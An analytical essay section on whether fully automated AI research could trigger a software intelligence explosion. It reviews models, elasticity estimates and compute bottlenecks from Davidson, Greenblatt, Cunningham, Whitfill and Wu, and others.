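Davidson and Houlden also had to set a limit in the model on how good software can get. They placed it between a million and ten thousand trillion times the training efficiency of the first fully automated researchers, or 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates. They based this partly on how much less computing a human brain seems to need to learn, and they call the limit a massive remaining uncertainty. It most affects the chance of ten years' progress in one year, because *r* falls steadily as software approaches the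 limit.

The headline probabilities mostly reflect a large initial jump in the pace of software progress, so they add little to the evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. Suppose software progress jumped on full automation and then held a steady pace. It would have to be 6 times as fast as before to fit three years of overall progress into one, and 20 times as fast to fit ten years into one. Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial jump implies chances of about 60% and 17% for these, nearly the same as in the full forecast. Runs of the model in which progress accelerates after the jump evidently come close to cancelling out those in which it slows.

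Davidson and Houlden also assume that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute is exactly 1, which means more labour always helps. If labour and chips matter equally, a hundredfold increase in labour raises research input tenfold. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research input. Because they assume an elasticity of 1, a shortage of chips can slow progress in their model but never cap it.

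They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers. They conclude more broadly that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than 3 times as fast and might be more than 10 times, but would not reach 30 times without a major change in how AI works. This is more cautious than *AI 2027*. By their rough calculation, the model gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than that scenario's median.

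### Greenblatt's three companies

Ryan Greenblatt's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) argues for a large initial jump without using a formal model. It compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing power, all on Nvidia H100 chips.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
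| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | What a leading company could hire while growing fast | The world's 100 best |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after full automation, with 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, giving each of them 50 years of working time per calendar year.

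SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff, a fiftieth of its time and none of its best people, so it would presumably achieve far less with the same computing power. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's entire output. The step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he infers that automation should make algorithmic progress at least 10 times as fast. His best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects a small gain has to explain why extra labour would stop mattering at roughly the level companies have today. Chan and colleagues make the same argument more briefly, noting that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

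Greenblatt considers why adding labour might help less than removing it hurts. Larger teams duplicate more work, so he made SlowCorp's workforce only 5 times smaller than NormalCorp's but AutomatedCorp's 50 times larger. A week is also very little time to get anything done, and having a few excellent researchers may matter more than filling the rest of the company with them.

Another possible reason is that companies already balance their spending on staff and chips. Greenblatt compares this to farming, where a wheat grower with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but one with a hundred times as much gains very little. He doubts that AI research is so finely balanced. Its use of computing power grew more than ten-million-fold in the years after AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and he sees no sign that research works only within a narrow range of labour and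 chips.

A commenter replied that this history may not support Greenblatt's argument, because research is limited by the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of the largest models, and that number did not grow. For example, a company with 100 chips might run ten experiments on 10 chips each. If it later has a million chips, ten thousand times as many, but each useful experiment takes 100,000, it can still run only ten.

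Greenblatt answered, with low confidence, that the company could instead aim for a training run about a thousandth of the size and do plenty of experiments close to that scale. He estimated that this would set the company back by a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter thought the strategy plausible, but doubted that researchers experimenting on models as small as GPT-2, from 2019, could have invented reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Models of that size may be too weak to learn this skill at all, in which case researchers would learn nothing from the experiments.

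If the commenter is right, a twentyfold speed-up looks doubtful, because AutomatedCorp can run no more large experiments than NormalCorp can. The companies also have very different numbers of chips per employee, with 625,000 at SlowCorp, 2,500 at NormalCorp and one at AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp is short of people, so its difficulties are weak evidence about a company that is short of chips. The comparison is some evidence against the view that extra labour would achieve almost nothing, but it is less useful for choosing between a speed-up of 3 and one of 20.

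Greenblatt thinks much depends on that choice. He finds it hard to see how a company that had sped up its algorithmic progress more than 20-fold could make less than three years' worth of overall AI progress in the following year, even if returns then diminished quickly.

### A bottleneck as a cost

Eth, Davidson and Greenblatt usually ask how much of the gain from automation a bottleneck would use up, not whether the bottleneck exists. Davidson and Houlden work through an example in a version of their model that includes the time needed to train new systems. Each time the pace of software progress doubles, the company has to halve the length of its training runs, which means using one doubling of efficiency on shorter runs instead of better models. If doubling the pace would otherwise have taken five doublings of software efficiency, it now takes six, so the forecast barely changes.

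They likewise treat scarce chips as lowering *r*, an effect that more efficient experiments and better choices can partly offset. Chan and colleagues reason similarly about data, since models already learn mathematics and coding partly from their own attempts, which a computer checks.

One reason for this view is that current research practices are choices that suit current conditions. Eth and Davidson describe the length of a training run as a compromise between the price of computing power, the value of finishing early and other considerations. When progress is fast, a model goes out of date sooner, so companies have more reason to pay for a shorter run. Companies also put money and effort into a step that holds up everything else, and an automated company would put in a great deal of AI labour as well.

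The history of computer hardware gives some support to Eth and Davidson's view. Improvements in chips have become harder to find, but Davidson earlier estimated returns (*r*) of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the chips used in AI. Eth and Davidson say these figures may be somewhat too high, but they are still some evidence that research can become much harder without *r* falling below 1.

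A company can keep working around a bottleneck only if the resources this takes grow more slowly than the gains that supply them. It can sustain one extra doubling of software for each doubling of pace. But if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, and those runs must keep growing to produce better models, the resources needed could grow as fast as the gains. Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data available suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in that way, but they consider it unclear whether experiments do.

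## The view that the outcome depends on quantities not yet measured

Better data could show whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and some researchers think it could also settle the rest of the dispute. They accept that AI systems already speed up AI research, but think that whether this is enough to keep progress accelerating depends on a few quantities that nobody outside the companies has measured well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this case most fully. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his eight co-authors are at American universities.

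Chan and colleagues ask when AI progress would show "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI systems alone could keep speeding it up, with no growth in human labour, chips or any other outside input. Full automation of research does not guarantee this, since the returns to research could still be too low. They treat such acceleration as a necessary condition for a software intelligence explosion.

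### Once round the loop

The model starts with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises as the computing power needed to train an AI system of a given ability falls. By one simple measure, the time it takes to train a system that matches GPT-2, *A* rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

Without help from AI, the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers and on what they have already found, measured by *A*. Let *a* be the percentage by which each month's improvement in *A* grows when *A* is 1% higher. When *A* is 1% higher, the improvement must also be 1% larger to keep *A* rising at the same percentage rate, so progress accelerates by itself only if *a* is above 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, and steady progress has needed more and more research effort.

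AI systems add another route. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and a more capable model makes more discoveries. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by *m*%, and 1% more capability raises the pace of discovery by *b*%, this route contributes *b* × *m*. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is then

*a* + (*b* × *m*) > 1

With invented figures of *a* = 0.4 and *m* = 1, progress fades if *b* is 0.5, because the sum is 0.9, and accelerates if *b* is 0.7, because the sum is 1.1.

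Since *b* is hard to observe, Cunningham and colleagues split it in two. They combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiments into a single quantity, research effort, and assume that new discoveries depend only on this effort and on past discoveries. They can then estimate *b* from how much a better model adds to research effort and how much extra effort adds to discovery. Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* gives

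returns to research × rise in effort per gain in capability × gain in capability per gain in efficiency > 1

The returns to research, *r*, are again estimated from the growth of efficiency and of effort, but effort now includes computing power as well as labour.

This form also avoids the problem of axes that affected Naam's calculation. If Epoch AI halved the size of each point on its capability index, each point would add half as much research effort, but the same improvement in algorithms would bring twice as many points, so the product would stay the same.

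### Where each input enters

| Input | Its place in the model | How a shortage could weaken the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | Produces algorithmic improvements, together with AI systems | AI systems help with some research tasks but not others, such as those that need taste |
| Experiment compute | Tests the ideas | Better AI researchers achieve little without more experiments |
| Inference compute (computing power for running trained models) | Determines how many AI researchers can work at once | A better model helps less if the company can run only a few copies |
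| Training compute | Determines, with the algorithms, how capable the next model is | Better algorithms bring smaller gains without larger training runs |
| Data | Also helps determine how capable the next model is | The model runs out of good material to learn from |

Adding these inputs to the model does not change the condition. A shortage of them lowers *b* or *m*, though it may do so only after AI labour has become plentiful. The loop can therefore meet the condition one year and fail it the next.

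Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI systems will probably improve some algorithms much more than others. By Amdahl's law, if two steps in training each use half of the computing power, eliminating one step's use entirely saves only half of the total. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. Code that already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip can at most double its efficiency. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in reducing the cost of running a model, and least in designing new model architectures.

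Training compute matters more if algorithmic improvements are scale-dependent, as much past progress seems to have been. In an extreme version of the model, an improvement works only if the company has enough training compute to exploit it, so a company with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop gaining from better algorithms. But researchers may have found scale-dependent improvements because their companies kept buying chips. With a fixed stock, they would have reason to look for improvements that suit smaller runs, and the historical record provides little evidence about those.

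A METR experiment that the paper cites provides some early evidence on inference compute. AI agents tried to shorten the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. If this is typical, a company gains little by running its agents for longer. However, the experiment covers only one task, and the agents' results come from a single run.

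The loop also needs only skill at improving algorithms. AI research could therefore accelerate, perhaps along with mathematics and programming, while models improve more slowly at work whose results are hard to check. The authors think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

This analysis assumes a fixed stock of chips. A fuller version of the model includes economic loops, in which better AI systems bring in revenue that buys more chips and data, and these are used to make better systems. These loops could sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. However, they are slower and depend on building data centres, which local opposition can stop. The paper reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The authors leave the economic loops out of their calculation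 because including them would require five more elasticities.

### A rough calculation

Cunningham and colleagues assume that the returns to research are 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, based on a 2024 estimate, and that research effort also triples, because staff and chips have each grown at about that rate. From the relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), they infer that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points. This assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in computing power would.

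These figures put the threshold at about a 15% increase in research effort for each one-point improvement in the model. That extra effort eventually raises efficiency by 15%, which is worth about one more point (15 × 0.065) and so replaces the gain that started the loop. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so on these assumptions Anthropic would have reached the threshold if adopting the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

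Nobody has measured the actual rise. For a rough figure, the authors compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The models are 16 points apart. At the start of this period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering at all, but by April 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. Each point would then lead to about 0.6 of another, and the gains would die away. The authors conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, but that it appears to be strengthening. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

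The threshold depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress, and the paper lists several other estimates. The table below shows the threshold recalculated for each of them, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Rise in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
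| 3 times (pretraining, used by the authors) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough, but that figure is probably too high. The authors think Anthropic's staff overestimated their gains, and the survey asked about people's work, which is only part of research effort. Researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to one estimate in the paper. If labour also counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point. The loop would then be about a fifth as strong as it needs to be, close to the weaker end of Naam's estimate.

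An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the figure would be 19% per point, or 6% after the same adjustment for labour.

The paper offers another way to estimate the missing number, the rise in research effort per ECI point. One more point seems to be worth about as much as running 15–30% more copies of a model. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on inference gives the rise in effort. For the rise to reach 15%, inference would have to account for at least half of all research spending. At the lower end of the range, the rise would fall just short of 15% even if all research spending went on inference.

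No company publishes inference's share of its research spending, but Inc. Russia reports that the agents OpenAI's researchers used in September 2026 would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding stock, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. If experiments took two-thirds of the research budget (an invented figure) and agents and pay split the rest two to one, inference would account for 22% of spending. At that share, the rise would be 3–7% per point. The estimate of how many extra copies a better model is worth comes from 2023 research on much older models, so this range is no more reliable than the other estimates.

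Most of these combinations leave the loop too weak to sustain itself, which supports the authors' conclusion about the present. The size of the shortfall varies widely among them, and that variation matters more for any forecast.

### What companies would have to disclose

Chan and colleagues are more inclined to expect an explosion. They agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it. But their review leaves a gap in the evidence on each bottleneck.

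| Bottleneck | Their reading of the evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Would probably not prevent an explosion, though the data are limited | Whether estimates of *r* based on training efficiency also apply to the efficiency of running models |
| Computing power | Mixed | Whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs |
| Data | Varies by field. Internet text is on track to grow too slowly to sustain even today's pace after 2028 | In how many fields models can learn from their own attempts instead |
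| Tasks that are hard to automate | Indirect, but suggests that they need not prevent an explosion | Which tasks these will be, and how much they will hold research back |
| Slow processes | No direct evidence | How far companies can avoid new runs by improving a finished model, or shorten them through more efficient training |

They want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to give standard reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports would cover how much each bottleneck slows progress, how fast algorithms improve, and what share of research contributions AI systems produce. They would also show how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Existing reporting rules either do not properly cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to measure. Chan and colleagues also ask for records of how companies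 supervise their internal AI systems and what goes wrong with those systems. These records would be more useful for assessing the danger of automated AI research than its speed.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for more detailed data on the training compute of models released since 2024, staff numbers by role and seniority, and spending on experiments and inference over time. A company could test how far labour can replace chips by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute. The trial would be expensive, though less so if it used AI labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

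In its November primer, AISI similarly describes the extent and speed of automation as uncertain, says there are reasons progress could slow as well as speed up, and asks what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. Its directors' letter to the prime minister, which lists several things that could slow progress, came out the same day. Inc. Russia notes that many of the statistics behind the letter came from the companies' own assessments. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards that would include openness about automated research.

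### Guidance or postponement

A critic could object that this position is compatible with almost any outcome, since it holds that the loop is too weak now, is getting stronger, and may or may not become strong enough soon. The model gives neither a date nor a probability to an official deciding whether to prepare for an explosion in 2027. Cunningham and colleagues have to rely on forecasters for probabilities. In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%.

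The method also becomes less reliable when it is most needed. Its estimate of the returns to research assumes steady progress, and the authors do not expect the estimate to hold once a feedback loop disturbs that progress. A single new model could change how much AI contributes to research, so the figures might be out of date before a company reported them.

People who hold this view would answer that uncertainty about the speed is no reason to delay preparing. Chan and colleagues want governments to draw up measures in advance and activate them as evidence arrives, because normal policymaking would be too slow once an explosion had begun. AISI's directors also warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, even though they "remain highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global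 action*.

People who hold this view could add that the model makes the other two camps' claims testable. If a software loop has already begun to sustain itself, it should be possible to show that each extra point of capability raises research effort by more than the threshold. Those who expect a permanent cap should predict that this increase will level off below the threshold, even as companies give AI systems more of the work.

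This answers the charge of postponement well, but 15% is still not a usable alarm level, because the threshold ranges from 7% to 42% depending on which published estimate of a single input is used. The trend would be a better guide than the level. Any company could start now to repeat the same survey with every new model and compare the answers with the same index. A steady exaggeration by its staff would then matter much less, and a doubling in the gain per point would be hard to dismiss.

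A trend can also reverse. In the model, this could happen as AI labour becomes plentiful and its contribution falls. How quickly it falls depends on how well AI labour can replace experiment compute. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's authors, had already tried to estimate this from the behaviour of AI companies, but their results were inconclusive.

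## Whether more research labour can make up for scarce computing power

A company that automated its research would gain a huge workforce but no extra chips. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that workforce from OpenAI's capacity to run models, which is about ten trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day. Models produce roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, once AI systems match experts at a similar running cost. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so their research labour could grow by a factor of several thousand. Progress could still stall if nearly all of these AI researchers had to wait for experiments.

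AI labour also uses chips. The estimate counts every chip that OpenAI uses to run models, including those that serve customers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### A formula for labour and chips

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any mix of inputs. The usual one for this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution:

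output = (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Output is the pace of software progress. *K* is experiment compute, and *L* is research labour, including the work of AI systems. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ expresses the same thing in a form that simplifies the algebra. ρ is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^α × *L*^(1 − α).

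Suppose compute and labour have equal weights (α = 0.5) and both start at 1, so that output also starts at 1. Compute then stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If σ is 0.67, then ρ is −0.5, so *L*^−0.5 shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term remains, and output approaches 0.5^(−2), or 4, so even unlimited labour would make progress no more than four times as fast. If σ is 0.83, then ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

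| Elasticity (σ) | Pace with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | no ceiling |

Ten times the labour raises the pace to between 2.3 and 4.3 times the original at every elasticity in the table. The pace differs greatly between elasticities only when labour grows enormously, so σ is hard to estimate from ordinary variation in the size of research teams. Any ceiling on the pace rises in proportion to the stock of chips. If σ is 0.67, doubling a company's chips raises the ceiling from four times the original pace to eight.

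### Evidence from four companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They first worked out what an explosion would require if AI systems could fully replace human researchers and the stock of chips stayed fixed. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, *r*, must be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight must be above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next much easier to find. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. Even if σ is below 1, a company could still speed up its research a good deal before reaching the ceiling.

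Their method estimates σ from how companies respond to prices. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies minimise their costs, each 1% fall in this relative price should raise the amount of computing per employee by σ%. A large response means chips and people are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu relied on a lot of guesswork for their data. They took headcounts from PitchBook, which did not separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from company accounts where they could, and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites. For the price of computing, they used the rental rates of the chips each company had probably used. They had Epoch AI's estimates of the compute behind each company's published models, but no series for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI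 in 2024.

This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When they used raw compute as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest training runs, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make labour and large experiments perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

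An invented example shows how the same purchases can support both results. Suppose the price of computing halves relative to wages, and a company responds by using four times as much computing per employee. Computing per employee has doubled twice while its price has halved once, so σ is 2. Over the same period, the company's largest training runs come to use eight times as much computing. An experiment that stays in proportion to those runs now costs four times as much relative to wages, and the company runs half as many per employee. The price of an experiment has quadrupled but the number per employee has only halved, so σ is 0.5.

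The answer therefore depends on which of the two versions is right, and that depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If researchers can learn enough from experiments that stay the same size, plentiful labour could sustain an explosion. If experiments must keep pace with the largest runs, better algorithms do not help a company run more of them because, as Chan and colleagues note, a more efficient algorithm reduces the computing power needed for the experiment and the full training run by the same proportion.

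Whitfill and Wu don't think it is obvious which version is right. They point out that accounting for the size of training runs reversed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the correct input. But the data for the frontier-experiments version are worse. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is always a third of training compute, so the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they cannot reliably estimate how companies respond to changes in it. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, when 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A different ratio would not be a problem if it had stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu accept that both estimates could be wrong if it had changed a lot.

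The raw-compute estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. With data from 2020 onwards, it drops to 1.49, and the margin of error includes 1. With a different way of calculating the price of computing, it drops to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. The difference might not matter in practice, since with equal weights an elasticity of 0.89 puts the ceiling at about 300 times the original pace. The frontier-experiments estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

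### Davidson's case against a low ceiling

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that scarce compute is the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but probably a weaker one than economic data suggest. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to a study of American manufacturing that put σ at about 0.7. Davidson calculates that the same value in AI research would cap the speed-up at about 6 times. Estimates from the wider economy imply ceilings of about 2 to 100 times. He thinks σ in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which would put any ceiling at 32 times or higher.

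Some of his reasons concern the economic estimates. They are hard to get right, and they often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas in an automated AI company it would increase several thousandfold. Davidson is right that the estimates can't be reliably extrapolated that far, but that only makes the ceiling more uncertain. It could be lower or higher than the estimates imply.

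Economists also tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that this is because firms need time to invent methods that make good use of a new mix of inputs. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI researchers to reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of years. They could redesign it that fast, but they would still need chips to test whether the new methods worked. Davidson adds that labour can in principle replace compute completely, because an unlimited number of AI researchers could do an experiment's calculations in their heads. He accepts that this isn't feasible in practice. AI researchers run on chips themselves, and doing the calculations this way would take far more computing than the experiment.

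A better objection is that the economic estimates cover the effect of more workers, but not of cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers compared a company whose researchers all matched its best employee with one whose researchers all matched its median employee. Their median guess was that the first would make progress six times as fast. With equal weights, a σ of 0.67 would not allow so large a gain. Whitfill and Wu's estimates have the same gap, since they treat all labour as alike. Eight guesses are not much evidence, though, and the sixfold figure probably overstates what a real company could gain, because its staff already includes some of its best researchers.

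Davidson's most important argument is that research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research effort then doubles whatever the elasticity is, because both inputs have doubled. A low elasticity holds back research only when one input grows more slowly than the other.

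This argument fails if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a company's compute. He also notes that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near the frontier than it could ten years earlier, yet algorithms kept improving. This history is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company that kept increasing its spending on chips could have run as many large experiments as before while the worldwide number fell. A company could also avoid the need for larger experiments for a while by keeping its models at the same level of ability and using each gain in efficiency to train them with less compute. It could then run more experiments near the frontier, but it would have to wait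 for a better model.

Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. With σ at 0.67, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress by a factor of only four. After discussing with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour, he thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This is an intuition, and he says a sceptic could reasonably accept a low ceiling.

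The formula treats labour and compute alike, so if σ is low, the gains from extra compute must also be limited when labour doesn't keep up. Since AlexNet, compute has grown far faster than the number of researchers, yet companies are still eager to buy more. This is hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.67 for raw compute. The σ for frontier experiments could still be low if, as the commenter on Greenblatt's essay argued, the number of those experiments did not grow.

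His last argument is that a company needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments. It might build better tools around existing models, for example, or have models generate their own training data. Having several possible routes makes a large speed-up more likely, but the speed-up will last only if the route that works keeps producing gains after researchers have found the easy ones.

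Davidson tentatively puts the chance of an explosion despite scarce compute at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as effective training compute rising at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no new hardware. He expects scarce compute to matter little while AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution, and more once AI labour reaches 100,000 times. The formula suggests that scarce compute would matter sooner. With 1,000 times the labour, research would go about 32 times as fast if σ were 1, but only about 10 times as fast if σ were 0.83.

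### The returns once compute counts

Even without a ceiling, scarce compute could prevent an explosion by reducing *r*. Ho and Whitfill, for example, lowered it from 1.9 to about 0.6 for language models. They assumed a σ of exactly 1, so the size of the cut depends only on labour's share of research input. They started from OpenAI's 2024 budget, with $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts labour's share at 41%. A more careful count that includes only research staff lowers the share to about 25%. Even at 41%, an *r* of 1.9 would fall to about 0.8.

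Ho and Whitfill's calculation leaves out Davidson's main argument, because it assumes that better software does not make experiments any cheaper. If each doubling of software efficiency also let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, there would be nothing to deduct and *r* would stay at 1.9. The truth probably lies between these extremes, and it is possible to calculate where the threshold falls. With labour's share at a third:

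| Estimate of *r* before the deduction | Extra useful experiments per chip, for each doubling of software efficiency, that keep *r* at 1 |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (language models, from paper counts) | 22% |
| 1.3 (computer vision, from paper counts) | 57% |
| 1.07 (mainly the efficiency of running language models) | 87% |

The first of these looks easy to meet, and the last, which uses Tadepalli's estimate, looks hard. All three estimates of *r* have wide margins of error, but the percentages are useful because a company could measure its own figure. It would need to check how many of its useful experiments needed less computing power as its software improved, and how much less.

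### Trials of labour against compute

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each improves an algorithm. They also want to know how well algorithms that succeed in small training runs work in large ones. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate σ. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a trial that would vary labour as well as compute.

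Such a trial would have to vary labour a great deal to be informative. Under the formula with equal weights, a team with twice as many researchers and the same compute would work 37% faster if σ is 0.67, 41% faster if it is 1, and 46% faster if it is 2. Research output is so hard to measure that a company would need a very large number of teams to tell these apart. With a hundred times the labour, the team would be about 3, 10 or 30 times as fast, respectively, and even a crude measure could show the difference.

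A company could not hire a hundred times as many people for each team, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying managers, but their survey has the same weakness as a trial that only doubles labour, because a manager would have to guess the answer to within a few percentage points.

If adding agents produces disappointing results, the team may have lacked compute or the agents may have been poor researchers. The company could tell which by giving the same number of agents different compute budgets. It would also have to repeat the trial with models of several sizes to find out whether experiments must get larger as frontier models do. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations have enough chips to run the largest of these tests.

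### Getting more from the same chips

Labour replaces compute when researchers find ways to learn more from the same chips. A hypothetical team has 10,000 chip-hours a month, enough for 100 experiments of 100 chip-hours each, and ten of those experiments lead to an improvement. The team then gains many AI researchers and uses them in three ways.

| Shortcut, added to those above it | Experiments a month | Improvements a month |
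|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| Think harder before choosing, so that 20% of experiments succeed | 100 | 20 |
| Stop half of the failing runs a quarter of the way through | 143 | 29 |
| Rewrite the code so that each experiment needs a third fewer chip-hours | 214 | 43 |

Together the shortcuts make the team more than four times as productive with no new chips, even though it still runs many bad experiments and lets half of the failures run to the end. Choosing better experiments could raise productivity the most, since in theory the team would find 100 improvements instead of ten if every experiment succeeded. Chan and colleagues report that, in some situations, AI systems can already predict better than human experts which research ideas will work.

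More efficient code does help, but the gains have sometimes been small. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, found algorithmic improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. Stopping training runs early is riskier than it appears in the table, because a team could discard methods that start badly but overtake the alternatives later in training.

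All three shortcuts also have limits. A team cannot succeed more than 100% of the time, save more compute than its failed experiments use, or get more computing out of a chip than the chip can do. The shortcuts are therefore good evidence for a one-off speed-up of several times, and perhaps of ten times or more. They don't show that research could keep accelerating, which would require experiments to keep using less compute as the easy savings disappear. Chan and colleagues suggest this might happen if researchers moved to approaches that depend less on compute, or found algorithmic improvements that need no experiments.

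### How fast companies can add chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of chips is currently growing about 3.3-fold a year, doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the invented team's shortcuts are worth about as much as 15 months of growth in chips. If σ is below 1 and experiments don't have to grow, the ceiling on the pace of research also rises 3.3-fold a year.

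A leading AI company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total for a while if the company takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had 10–15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most resources probably used less than half between them. But even if OpenAI had acquired every AI chip in the world at that point, it would have had only about seven to ten times as many as before.

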